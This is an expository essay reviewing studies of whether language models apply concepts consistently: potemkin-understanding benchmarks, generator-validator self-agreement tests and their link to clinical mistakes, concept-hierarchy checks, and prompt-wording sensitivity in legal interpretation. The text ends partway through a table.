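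Requiring a correct definition also excludes few cases, since about 211 of the 224 definitions were correct. The potemkin rate is therefore nearly an ordinary error rate on the three tasks.

The results by field are more revealing than the totals. The table averages the rates that Mancoridis and colleagues report for the seven models.

| Field | Classifying (doubled) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
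| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

In game theory, models classified examples fairly well but were bad at producing them. The constraints in the prompts may explain much of this. One prompt required a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Another required a game in which a player chooses the first action with a stated probability at equilibrium. Someone who understands equilibrium could still get the algebra wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of these generation tasks, which suggests that the tasks were hard for them.

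Alcock and Simpson (2009) studied how mathematics students use definitions when they classify sequences of numbers. They chose "increasing" and "decreasing" because the definitions are logically simple. With a definition as complicated as that of a limit, a wrong answer might only show that the student couldn't follow the definition.

The pattern is reversed for the psychological biases. Models could usually write a passage that psychologists judged to show two biases and avoid a third, but they did little better than guessing when identifying biases in the Reddit posts. The low scores more likely reflect ambiguity in real posts than ignorance of the concepts, since a model that didn't know what catastrophizing was could hardly write convincing examples of it. When two psychologists saw a bias and one didn't, the answer key recorded a bias, and the study marked a model wrong if it agreed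 with the third psychologist.

The literary prompts tested instruction-following as well as understanding of the concept. Each prompt combined a theme, a required word and a rule of form, such as using no pronouns, and graders checked the answer against these constraints. A correct haiku that left out the required word could therefore count as a failure to understand haiku.

The overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 graded edits. If every concept counted equally, the rate would be about 0.35.

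Some of the errors in the totals have little to do with misunderstanding a concept, but other failures remain. GPT-4o's haiku and triangle errors involved no ambiguity and almost no calculation, and models still got about a fifth of the yes/no questions in game theory wrong. The scores for individual models are also imprecise. Each model generated only one answer per concept, so its generation rate has a standard error of about 0.09, and the test can't distinguish a lasting misunderstanding from one unlucky sample.

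### Whether models accept their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that misapply a term have a stable wrong idea of it or conflicting ones. They asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed the model each example and asked whether it was a true instance. If a model gives "time" and "mine" as an example of a slant rhyme and then classifies the pair as not a slant rhyme, its answers are inconsistent.

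The researchers define incoherence as the share of examples on which the model's verdict conflicts with its original intention, again doubled so that guessing scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which corresponds to conflicts on about 32% of its own examples, or roughly 102 out of 320. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, with conflicts on about four of 320 examples, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, with conflicts on about six. Both are reasoning models, which their developers trained to write out a chain of thought before answering.

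The average score was 0.22, but seven of the nine models scored 0.19 or less and the other two scored above 0.6. The paper concludes that models' failures reflect "deeper internal incoherence" as well as incorrect understanding. The evidence supports that for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself on this test and still got about 24% of the classifications and half of the edits wrong. Its errors look more like a stable misunderstanding, a disagreement with the answer key or a lack of skill at the tasks.

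A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model chooses the examples. A model that always offers a famous, textbook haiku will easily recognise it later, but it might still misjudge an awkward poem by somebody else. Similarly, a model used in a hospital would have to deal with patients whose symptoms don't match the textbook.

The test also exposes a gap in the theory, because the definition of potemkin understanding assumes that a model has a single interpretation of a concept. If a model contradicts itself, it makes more sense to ask how often its answers conflict than which interpretation it holds.

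### Is the automated estimate a lower bound?

Writing examples and hiring psychologists is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also designed an automated test. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, they asked it to write five more questions on the same concept and answer them. They then asked it to introduce a subtle error into each answer. In separate queries, the same model graded both the original and the altered answers. It should mark the originals correct and the altered ones incorrect, and each wrong grade counts as a potemkin.

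In one example, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins in an exam question. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two people were third cousins. This answer was correct, but when asked to grade it, the model marked it wrong.

The overall rate was 0.62. This figure includes the usual doubling, so 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. The researchers call 0.62 a lower bound. They argue that if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both show a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses the mistake, so the true rate can only be higher.

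That argument covers the answers that the model gave as correct, but the full list of cases shows that it doesn't cover the altered ones.

| Model tried to write | Answer was really | Grade | Counted? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer | Right | Correct | No | Nothing |
| A right answer | Right | Incorrect | Yes | The grading |
| A right answer | Wrong | Incorrect | Yes | The answer |
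| A right answer | Wrong | Correct | No | Both |
| A wrong answer | Wrong | Incorrect | No | Nothing |
| A wrong answer | Wrong | Correct | Yes | The grading |
| A wrong answer | Right | Correct | Yes | The attempt to add an error |
| A wrong answer | Right | Incorrect | No | Both |

The problem is in the seventh row. Suppose a model answers 100 related questions correctly and then tries to make each answer wrong, but 30 of the changes are so slight that the answer is still right. It then grades all 200 answers correctly. The test counts 30 potemkins in 200 grades, or 15%, and reports a rate of 0.30 for a model that made no mistake in answering or grading. Sometimes a model fails to write a wrong answer on request because it doesn't understand the concept, but it may only have made the change too subtle.

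Other counted cases needn't involve a misunderstanding either. Under the instructions, the grader could accept an answer only if both the answer and its reasoning were completely correct, so a right answer with a careless explanation could fail. And people who know a subject well still miss subtle errors when they proofread. A grader that approved everything would get half of the grades wrong and score 1. Llama-3.3, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL scored between 0.82 and 0.86, which could mean that they were lenient, that they were bad at introducing errors into answers, or that they misunderstood the concepts. The published rates combine the original and altered answers, so they don't show which of these explains the scores. Reporting the two separately would help a great deal.

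Even if every counted case revealed a misunderstanding, the minimum would be 31% of the grades, not 62%. The estimate could still be too low, because the test misses the cases in the fourth and eighth rows. It is best read as a rough measure of how often a model's answers and grades conflict, not as an upper or lower bound on misunderstanding.

The three measures also rank the models very differently:

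| Model | Potemkin rate, classifying | Incoherence | Automated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | not tested | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | not tested | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

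Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best automated score but nearly the worst incoherence, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the worst automated score but rarely rejected its own examples. If all three tests measured the same lack of understanding, the rankings should be much more alike. One of these scores is therefore not a good substitute for another when choosing between models.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

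In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't rhyme, and then acknowledges that it doesn't. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would give this combination of answers, but they had no human comparison group. They support the claim with examples they chose because people typically wouldn't make those mistakes, so the examples can't show how often people make other mistakes.

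People contradict themselves about ordinary categories. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 college students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them again in a second session. The students were consistent about clear members, such as chairs in the category of furniture, and clear non-members, such as cucumbers. On intermediate cases, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and frequently changed their answers between sessions.

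Borderline cases are common. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes a study by the psychologist James Hampton in which people just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely excluded sponges. He found no obvious break between members and non-members.

This evidence goes against the idea that people always have one fixed interpretation, but it doesn't excuse the models' incoherence. Whether a game is zero-sum has a definite answer, unlike whether bookends are furniture. The models' average incoherence was also lower for psychological biases (0.12), where the boundaries are vaguest, than for game theory (0.31). If vague boundaries caused the incoherence, it should have been highest for biases.

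Research on mathematics teaching is a closer match, because mathematical definitions are exact. Researchers distinguish a concept's formal definition from a student's concept image, which is everything the student associates with the term, such as typical pictures and examples. *Different views*, an article on how students understand functions, cites many studies that found considerable discrepancies between the definitions students gave and the concept images they used. Parts of one student's concept image can even contradict each other, because the student uses them in different contexts. The article calls this compartmentalization, and a model that uses one rule to define haiku and another to classify them seems to do much the same thing.

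*Concept Image*, a summary of this research, cites a 1981 study by David Tall and Shlomo Vinner in which four students gave a correct formal definition and three of them applied it to the problems. The numbers are tiny, but the one failure shows that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use. *Surprises from mathematics education research*, which discusses a 2004 paper by Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward, also treats it as well documented that people don't quickly switch from their image of a concept to its definition.

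Students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition doesn't always show understanding. This is partly why teachers set problems. The paper concedes in part that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until we had seen the student apply it a few times.

Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and also k correct classifications. They then counted a model as understanding the concept if it got ten further questions right. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no extra classifications to 0.40 with four. They call the improvement modest, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If answers are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time would pass about 20% of the time, and one that is right 91% of the time would pass about 39% of the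 time, so the rise corresponds roughly to an improvement from 85% to 91% on single questions. Adding four classifications to a definition makes the test more useful, but it is still far from sufficient for a model that will be used in a hospital.

The remaining claim about people is that they differ from models in degree, and measuring that difference would require testing people on the same tasks. Adults who can explain the 5-7-5 pattern would probably fill a four-syllable gap correctly more often than GPT-4o did. It is much less clear that they would do better than GPT-4o at constructing a game with a prescribed equilibrium, or at guessing how three psychologists voted on a Reddit post.

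### What newer models have changed

All these results come from models from 2024 and early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on 2026 models, so the rates of 0.55 and 0.40 may not hold for current models. The newer evidence comes from related tests.

The closest test is in a later suite of twelve by Mancoridis and Hitzig. It asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge their own valid and invalid examples. On the incoherence scale used above, the models scored about 0.11 on valid examples and 0.33 on invalid ones, for an average of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts and the mix of models were different, so the matching averages don't show a lack of progress. GPT-4o, which scored 0.64 in the earlier study, came close to perfect agreement on several tests of this general kind in the later one. Scores evidently depend a great deal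 on the concepts and prompts, so a model's score on one set is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined a related gap, between judging whether single items are acceptable and listing all the acceptable ones. Two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, each nearly closed the gap on one simple kind of task, but neither closed it on both kinds tested, and both kept a large gap on computer code. The experimenters switched off the models' reasoning for this comparison. The result may not hold with reasoning on, because reasoning models rarely contradicted themselves in the 2025 study.

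Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples, which is another way of applying a concept. Drucker and Mahowald had one instance of a model propose counterexamples to a definition and another repair the definition, for thousands of cycles across 20 concepts. Human experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, so models' trouble applying definitions extends beyond tasks involving syllables and payoffs.

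A hospital can run its own version of the original test with a few days' work. The tester would ask the assistant to define "urgent", label written cases, write new urgent and routine cases, and change one detail in a routine note so that the patient becomes urgent. Clinicians would have to supply the correct answers and should set aside any case they disagree on. Newly written cases would be better than ones from a public benchmark, which a newer model may have seen in training. The tester should run each prompt several times, so that a single chance error isn't mistaken for a misunderstanding. A few nurses should do the same tasks, so that the hospital can compare the assistant's error rate with the one it already tolerates.

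## Testing whether a model agrees with its own output

Developers often have a model check its own work. For example, a coding agent reviews a program change it wrote, and a medical assistant checks that its draft advice contains the necessary warnings. The review is useful only if the model applies the same concept when it reviews the work as when it produced it. If an assistant uses one meaning of "urgent" to label a patient and another to review the label, it may reject a correct label or approve a wrong one.

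*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* tested several models and found that they were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at answering in the first place.

A generator–evaluator test measures whether a model agrees with its own output. The model produces something meant to fit a description, then judges in a separate query whether it fits. The experiment in which models rejected their own slant rhymes was one such test.

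*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison. In its opening example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4 agreed with its own answers 76% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 95% on general-knowledge questions but only 52% when GPT-4 had to write in a persona that conflicted with the task.

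Li and colleagues also noticed that a model that approves everything would agree with itself perfectly. For some tasks, they therefore asked the model sometimes for a correct answer and sometimes for an incorrect one, and counted agreement only when its verdict matched the request. For other tasks, the model had to choose between two texts, and they shuffled the order of the texts.

Researchers can also compare probabilities instead of single answers, but a model may accept an answer that it would rarely produce. Asked for a noble gas, it is much more likely to choose helium than oganesson, although both are correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this with a second prompt that requests a wrong answer:

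- adjusted score = log P(answer, when the prompt requests a correct one) − log P(answer, when the prompt requests an incorrect one)

Suppose the two probabilities are 40% and 2% for helium, and 0.2% and 0.01% for oganesson. The first is 20 times the second in both cases, so the two gases get the same score, as they should. The researchers use these scores to train models to agree with their own checks.

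### Twelve tests in three families

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mancoridis and Hitzig extended the comparison to twelve tests. They took questions from five benchmarks, two of general reasoning and three closer to professional work, including medicine and finance. The model first names a concept the question depends on, in at most three words, and then plays both roles in each test.

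Two of the tests involve edited multiple-choice questions. In "None of the above", the model has to change a question so that all the original options are wrong, and add a new option that is right. The prompt gives the example "What is 3 + 5?", with 8 as the first option. Changing the question to "What is 3 + 15?" makes every original option wrong. The model then answers its new question in a separate query, and the researchers count agreement if it picks "None of the above". In the other test, the model has to edit the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct.

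Four tests concern rationales, the explanations a model gives for its answers. In "Correct for incomplete reason", the model must answer correctly but leave a key step out of its explanation. In the example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. The second prompt presents the answer and asks whether it is correct but has incomplete reasoning. A "yes" counts as agreement. The other three tests pair a right answer with a right reason, a right answer with a wrong reason, and a wrong answer with a wrong reason.

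The remaining six tests cover categories and properties. In one, the model names an example of a concept and lists the example's attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium, with attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important. When asked whether the example had all the listed attributes, it answered no.

The researchers don't check whether the model succeeded in the first step. If it failed and then correctly judges that it failed, the result counts as a contradiction, as in the automated potemkin test. Mancoridis and Hitzig did have GPT-5 Pro check 200 outputs against the instructions, and it flagged 37. They reviewed ten of the flagged outputs and ten of the others by hand and found that all twenty complied. This check covered the outputs' format but not their content.

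On multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers dropped every question that the model got wrong in its original form, so the scores mostly measure consistency on questions a model can already answer. They also excluded refusals, such as when GPT-5.2 declined to give a 56-year-old a deliberately wrong explanation of how often to exercise. Because of these exclusions, the models weren't all scored on exactly the same questions.

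### Adjusting for guessing

A model that guesses will agree with itself half the time on a yes/no test but only a quarter of the time on a test with four options. Chance-adjusted agreement puts the two on one scale. Let C be the raw agreement rate and p the rate that guessing would give:

- chance-adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For a raw agreement of 80%:

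- on a yes/no test, (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60
- on a four-option test, (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73

A negative score means the model agrees with itself less often than it would by guessing. On yes/no tests, the adjusted score is 1 minus the incoherence score from the potemkin study.

The lowest possible score depends on the number of options. A model that never agrees with itself scores −1 on a yes/no test but −0.33 on a four-option test. A complete failure on a yes/no test therefore lowers an average across several tests more than a complete failure on a four-option test does.

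### How often models agreed with themselves

The study covered ten models, 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances, or about 33 per model on each test. The newest models date from late 2025. The table gives the pooled results for the ten yes/no tests.

| What the model had to recognise in its own output | Raw agreement | Chance-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| An example that lacks at least one listed attribute | 96% | 0.91 |
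| A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with a wrong reason | 90% | 0.79 |
| An example that has all the listed attributes | 89% | 0.78 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a right reason | 83% | 0.66 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A right answer with a wrong reason | 79% | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete reason | 46% | −0.08 |

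Models were good at recognising single examples and worse at judging explanations. The lower score for lists of examples may partly reflect their length, because one doubtful item makes the whole list fail.

Several models had difficulty with the edited questions. On "None of the above", GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. The order reversed on the other editing test, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 and Gemini scored 0.26. Each score has a standard error of about 0.16, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Gemini and the two GPT models on "None of the above" is too large to be sampling error alone.

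Models also differed widely on the yes/no tests. GPT-4o recognised all of the right answers it had paired with wrong reasons, scoring 1.00, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. Mistral Large agreed only 28% of the time that its invalid examples were invalid (−0.44), but it confirmed all of its lists of properties.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every list it had written to contain a wrong attribute, but it accepted only 39% of the lists it had meant to be entirely right. That looks more like strict reviewing than confusion about the concepts. A hospital might want a strict reviewer if a nurse has time to check the extra warnings, but a single average over the twelve tests would show only that the model is less consistent.

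To check that the results were repeatable, Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 instances five times each with identical prompts. On average, the most common verdict for an instance appeared in 92.3% of its reruns. Random verdicts would average about 69%, because the most common of five yes/no verdicts always accounts for at least three of them. The observed rate is well above that, so sampling variation explains only some of the disagreements. The incomplete-reason test was among the least repeatable, at 85.9%. Mistral Large was the least repeatable model, at 82.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most repeatable, at 96.0%.

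### Whether consistent models make fewer clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models on a set of medical mistakes and found that those with higher self-consistency repeated more of the mistakes. This is evidence against using self-consistency to choose between two models that do equally well on exams.

The mistakes come from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had one model play a patient and another a doctor, and used judge models to find the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the doctor proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen without mentioning any major interaction, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. A model then turned each mistake into a short scenario designed to provoke it again. The researchers kept the 3,390 of 7,010 scenarios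 in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes.

The set involved no real patients, although the Mancoridis and Hitzig lay summary describes it as "real-world medical errors". The scenarios are also deliberately hard. GPT-5.2, the best of twelve models, handled 53% of the scenarios correctly, while GPT-4o handled 15%.

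Mancoridis and Hitzig chose 49 medical concepts from the labels attached to these mistakes, including triage, seizure management and bleeding risk. For each pair of a model and a concept, they measured three things:

- Y, the share of the concept's mistakes that the model repeated (a mistake with three labels counts as a third of a mistake for each)
- A, the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, which averaged 0.90
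- C, the model's chance-adjusted agreement, averaged over the twelve tests

They then fitted a fractional logit model, a form of regression for outcomes between 0 and 1:

- expected Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C))

A positive β₂ means that more consistent models repeat more mistakes when exam accuracy is equal. Across 440 pairs, β₂ was 1.116. An average model in this set repeats about 70% of the mistakes. If its consistency score were 0.2 higher, the formula would predict about 74%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes.

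Two-way clustering, which allows for similarities among results from the same model and among results for the same concept, gave p = 0.036 for the link. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Treating one model's results on different concepts as independent gives a much smaller value (p < 0.000001), but this overstates the evidence because the 49 results from one model aren't independent evidence about models in general.

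The researchers also compared concepts within each model by giving every model its own baseline. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so knowing that a model was more consistent about seizures than about bleeding risk didn't help predict which one it would make more mistakes on.

### What a comparison between models can show

The 440 pairs come from only a few models, probably nine. The suite had ten, but the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the clinical analysis because its provider withdrew access, and they also left out Grok. One appendix still gives the number of models as ten, but nine models and 49 concepts would make 441 pairs, which is close to the 440 reported.

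With so few models, the p-value of 0.036 is probably too low. The usual formula assumes many clusters, and a common correction for nine clusters would give about 0.07. One unusual model could also greatly change the result.

Besides consistency, these models differ in developer, age, training and the length of their answers. Many of the clinical mistakes are omissions, so a model that writes long, cautious answers would avoid some of them however consistently it used its concepts. Because the comparison can't separate these causes, it can't show that making a model more consistent would lead it to make more mistakes, or that the next model a developer releases will follow the pattern.

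The choice of scenarios may also have contributed. Proniakin and colleagues kept only mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated, so the set probably makes those two models look worse than a neutral set would. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more consistent models, scoring at least 0.81 on three of the four rationale tests, and the selection may have increased the number of mistakes counted against it.

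The evidence against a link within models is also weak. The published figures imply that each model had one try at each test for each concept, so a consistency score for one concept rests on only twelve answers. If those answers were unrelated, the scores would vary across pairs of model and concept with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The actual standard deviation was 0.21, so most of the variation could be noise, and a real link within models could easily go undetected.

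The study does show that, among these models, agreement with their own output was not a sign of clinical safety. A hospital that had chosen the most self-consistent model would have had no reason to expect fewer of these mistakes. The evidence that consistency doesn't guarantee safety is much stronger than the evidence for a trade-off between the two, which is what Mancoridis and Hitzig's term "consistency dilemma" suggests.

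### The test behind much of the link

Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out a different test each time. In most cases the results changed little. But without "Correct for incomplete reason", the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.617, and with two-way clustering it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

Under the scoring rule in the appendix, a model is consistent if it judges its own explanation to be incomplete, and inconsistent if it judges the explanation to be sufficient. In the consistent example, GPT-5.1 recommended hospital admission for a man with lung disease and fever, then agreed that its explanation left something out. In the inconsistent example, GPT-5 correctly named the disorder behind a girl's knee pain, then denied that its explanation was incomplete.

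This scoring makes the link between consistency and mistakes hard to interpret. The paper suggests that the test resembles a common failure in triage, where a model gives sensible general advice but omits the warning that matters. In one scenario, a patient's seizures had increased from once a month to once or twice a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the experts thought the patient needed care that day. If overlooking gaps caused such mistakes, models that noticed the gaps in their own explanations should have made fewer mistakes. Yet those models score as consistent on this test, and dropping the test weakens the link.

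One possible explanation is thoroughness. Suppose a thorough model tries to write an incomplete explanation but includes everything that matters. If it then truthfully says the explanation is complete, the test counts it as inconsistent. A model that writes sketchy explanations passes easily. If the thorough model also includes more warnings in its medical advice, it will repeat fewer mistakes, and consistency will appear harmful even though the difference comes from thoroughness. Mancoridis and Hitzig can't rule this out with their data, because they didn't have anyone judge whether the explanations were incomplete.

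Even the example in the prompt is doubtful. The appendix says that the explanation, which shows that 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3, doesn't prove 11 is prime because it doesn't also rule out 5. But any number between 2 and 24 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 is prime, so the explanation is enough for anyone who knows this. A model that correctly called it complete would count as contradicting itself.

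### Do some models just say yes more often?

On all ten yes/no tests, "yes" counts as the consistent answer. Even when the model has to find a fault, the question is whether the example is invalid or the reasoning wrong. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 1.00 on all ten. One that answered "yes" 80% of the time, regardless of the question, would score 0.60, because the adjustment assumes that a guesser says "yes" half the time. Li and colleagues had designed their tests to avoid this problem.

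A tendency to say yes could also explain the clinical result. In another scenario, a patient with heart disease and a tight chest asks whether the problem is really anxiety. A model inclined to agree might accept that suggestion and play down the possibility of a heart problem. Agreeable models would therefore score higher on consistency and also be more prone to mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that researchers need to do more to separate a tendency to agree from real consistency.

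There is evidence that judge models are too approving. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but fewer than 25% of the invalid feedback. In five of the ten yes/no tests, however, a model that approved of all its own output would have to answer "no" rather than "yes", and would fail. The models in the suite usually passed four of those five, so most of them can't have been approving their own work indiscriminately.

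Models do not always lean towards yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice between two options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no format moved all five towards "no". GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral version and answered "no", which meant the same thing, 2,145 times in the yes/no version. A general habit of saying yes is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4o's high scores. But the size of the shift towards "no" varied widely between models, and comparisons between models are sensitive to such differences.

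A better design would show the model both its valid example and its invalid example, and ask about each in two separate queries, one asking whether it is valid and the other whether it is invalid. Half of the consistent answers would then be "no", and a model that always said yes would score 0. Mancoridis and Hitzig could also have measured how often each model says yes in general and added that rate to their regression.

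The same problem affects anyone who uses a model's approval rate as an estimate of its accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that calls everything correct will report 100% whatever the truth. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge approves and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The expected approval rate is then:

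- approval rate = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true accuracy of 50% appears as 60%, and a true accuracy of 95% appears as 87%. A hospital can estimate q₁ and q₀ by having clinicians label a sample of answers, and then solve the equation for θ.

### Testing a hierarchy of concepts

Testers can take cases from an existing hierarchy of concepts so that the model can't choose easy examples. For example, anything true of all surgeons must be true of cardiac surgeons, so if surgeons are doctors, cardiac surgeons are too.

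Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from such relations. They took hierarchies in eight fields, including medical occupations, financial products and music genres, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Software worked out which further relations followed, and added some false ones. The researchers then grouped more than 30,000 questions into about 6,000 clusters. Most clusters put one relation in four equivalent wordings, such as:

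- Is a cardiac surgeon a type of surgeon?
- Is every kind of cardiac surgeon also a surgeon?

Other clusters contain a whole chain of inference, with several wordings of each step. All the questions in a cluster should get the same answer, yes or no, and a mixture counts as inconsistent. If the answers all match but contradict Wikidata, the researchers call it consistent disagreement.

Eleven models from four families (DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral) gave mixed answers in roughly 7–10% of clusters, and neither larger models nor newer versions did noticeably better. The models consistently disagreed with Wikidata in about 2% of clusters, mostly by denying a relation that Wikidata contains. Only about 15% of these disagreements, or 0.3% of all clusters, involved affirming a relation that Wikidata lacks, so the models were not simply answering yes.

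One odd answer is enough to make a cluster inconsistent, so even a low error rate on these elementary questions can make 10% of clusters inconsistent. If answers go wrong independently, an error rate of 2.6% gives a four-question cluster a 10% chance of a mixed result and a six-question cluster about a 15% chance. The music genre clusters were the longest, averaging six questions, and also stood out for their inconsistency, which may be partly due to their length.

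Vague categories probably also explain some of the disagreements. The disagreements about music centred on a few areas such as English folk and country music, and contributors to Wikidata don't all mean the same thing by "country music". Uceda-Sosa and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models and a database to find entries that people should check.

A hospital could do the same with its triage protocol. If every baby under three months with a fever is urgent, so is a three-week-old with a fever and a runny nose. The tester should also include cases the rule doesn't cover, such as a four-month-old, to catch a model that classifies every case as urgent. If several models' answers contradict the protocol at the same point, the clinicians who wrote it should check whether the wording is clear.

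## Testing whether rewording a question changes the answer

A few American judges and legal scholars have begun asking chatbots what disputed words mean. Sensitivity to wording matters especially in court, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for the wording that gives the answer it wants. Other researchers have tested how much the chatbots' answers depend on how the question is worded.

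### Asking chatbots what words mean

American courts often read a contract or statute according to its ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers of American English would take the text to mean. Judges usually rely on their own sense of the language and on dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or large collections of text.

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, also asked chatbots about the meaning of disputed terms. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a family's daughter was injured on an in-ground trampoline that a contractor had installed in their backyard. The dispute was over whether his insurance for "landscaping" covered the claim, so Newsom asked, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" In *U.S. v. Deleon* he asked the same about "physically restrained", because a prison sentence depended on whether that phrase describes someone held at gunpoint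 but not touched.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) set out Judge Kevin Newsom's reasoning in *Prompting from the bench*. He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. In *Deleon* he was more cautious and described chatbots as an aid to use alongside dictionaries. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already argued more broadly in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that an imperfect model could help courts read contracts, as long as it was harder to misuse than the alternatives.

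Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that models' answers are often arbitrary, and that even a stable answer may not measure what people mean by a word. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model's definition of "landscaping" probably reflects what people write about words, in dictionaries and online forums, more than how people use them. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, made slight changes to Newsom's two queries and got the opposite answers. They searched for wordings that would do this, so their result shows that a determined lawyer could find one, but not how often an innocent rewording would change the answer.

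### Nine forms of one question

Purushothama and colleagues measured this with nine fixed forms of a question, which they illustrate with the trampoline dispute. Each form begins "Considering just how the word 'landscaping' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". The table shortens the rest of each question and shows which answer means that the policy covers John, the contractor.

| Form | Answer if the policy covers John |
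|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Do you agree that "John is covered"? | Yes |
| Do you agree that "John is not covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "John is covered"? | No |
| Do you disagree that "John is not covered"? | Yes |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B |

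A consistent model gives the same yes-or-no answer to four of the nine forms, the opposite answer to three, and a different letter in each of the two multiple-choice forms, because the options are swapped. If a model always answered "yes" and always picked A, its answers would imply that John is covered in five forms and not covered in four.

The researchers gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each in all nine forms. The disputes came from an earlier experiment in which 1,338 people judged whether a policy covered a loss. In one dispute, the policy covered "car accessories" and an accident had damaged the driver's GPS device. Fourteen of the models had openly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other was GPT-4. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible first words of its reply, such as "yes" and "no", instead of reading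 written replies.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine forms. The table shows the full distribution alongside the one expected from nine coin tosses.

| Forms giving the same verdict | GPT-4 | All 15 models | Coin tosses |
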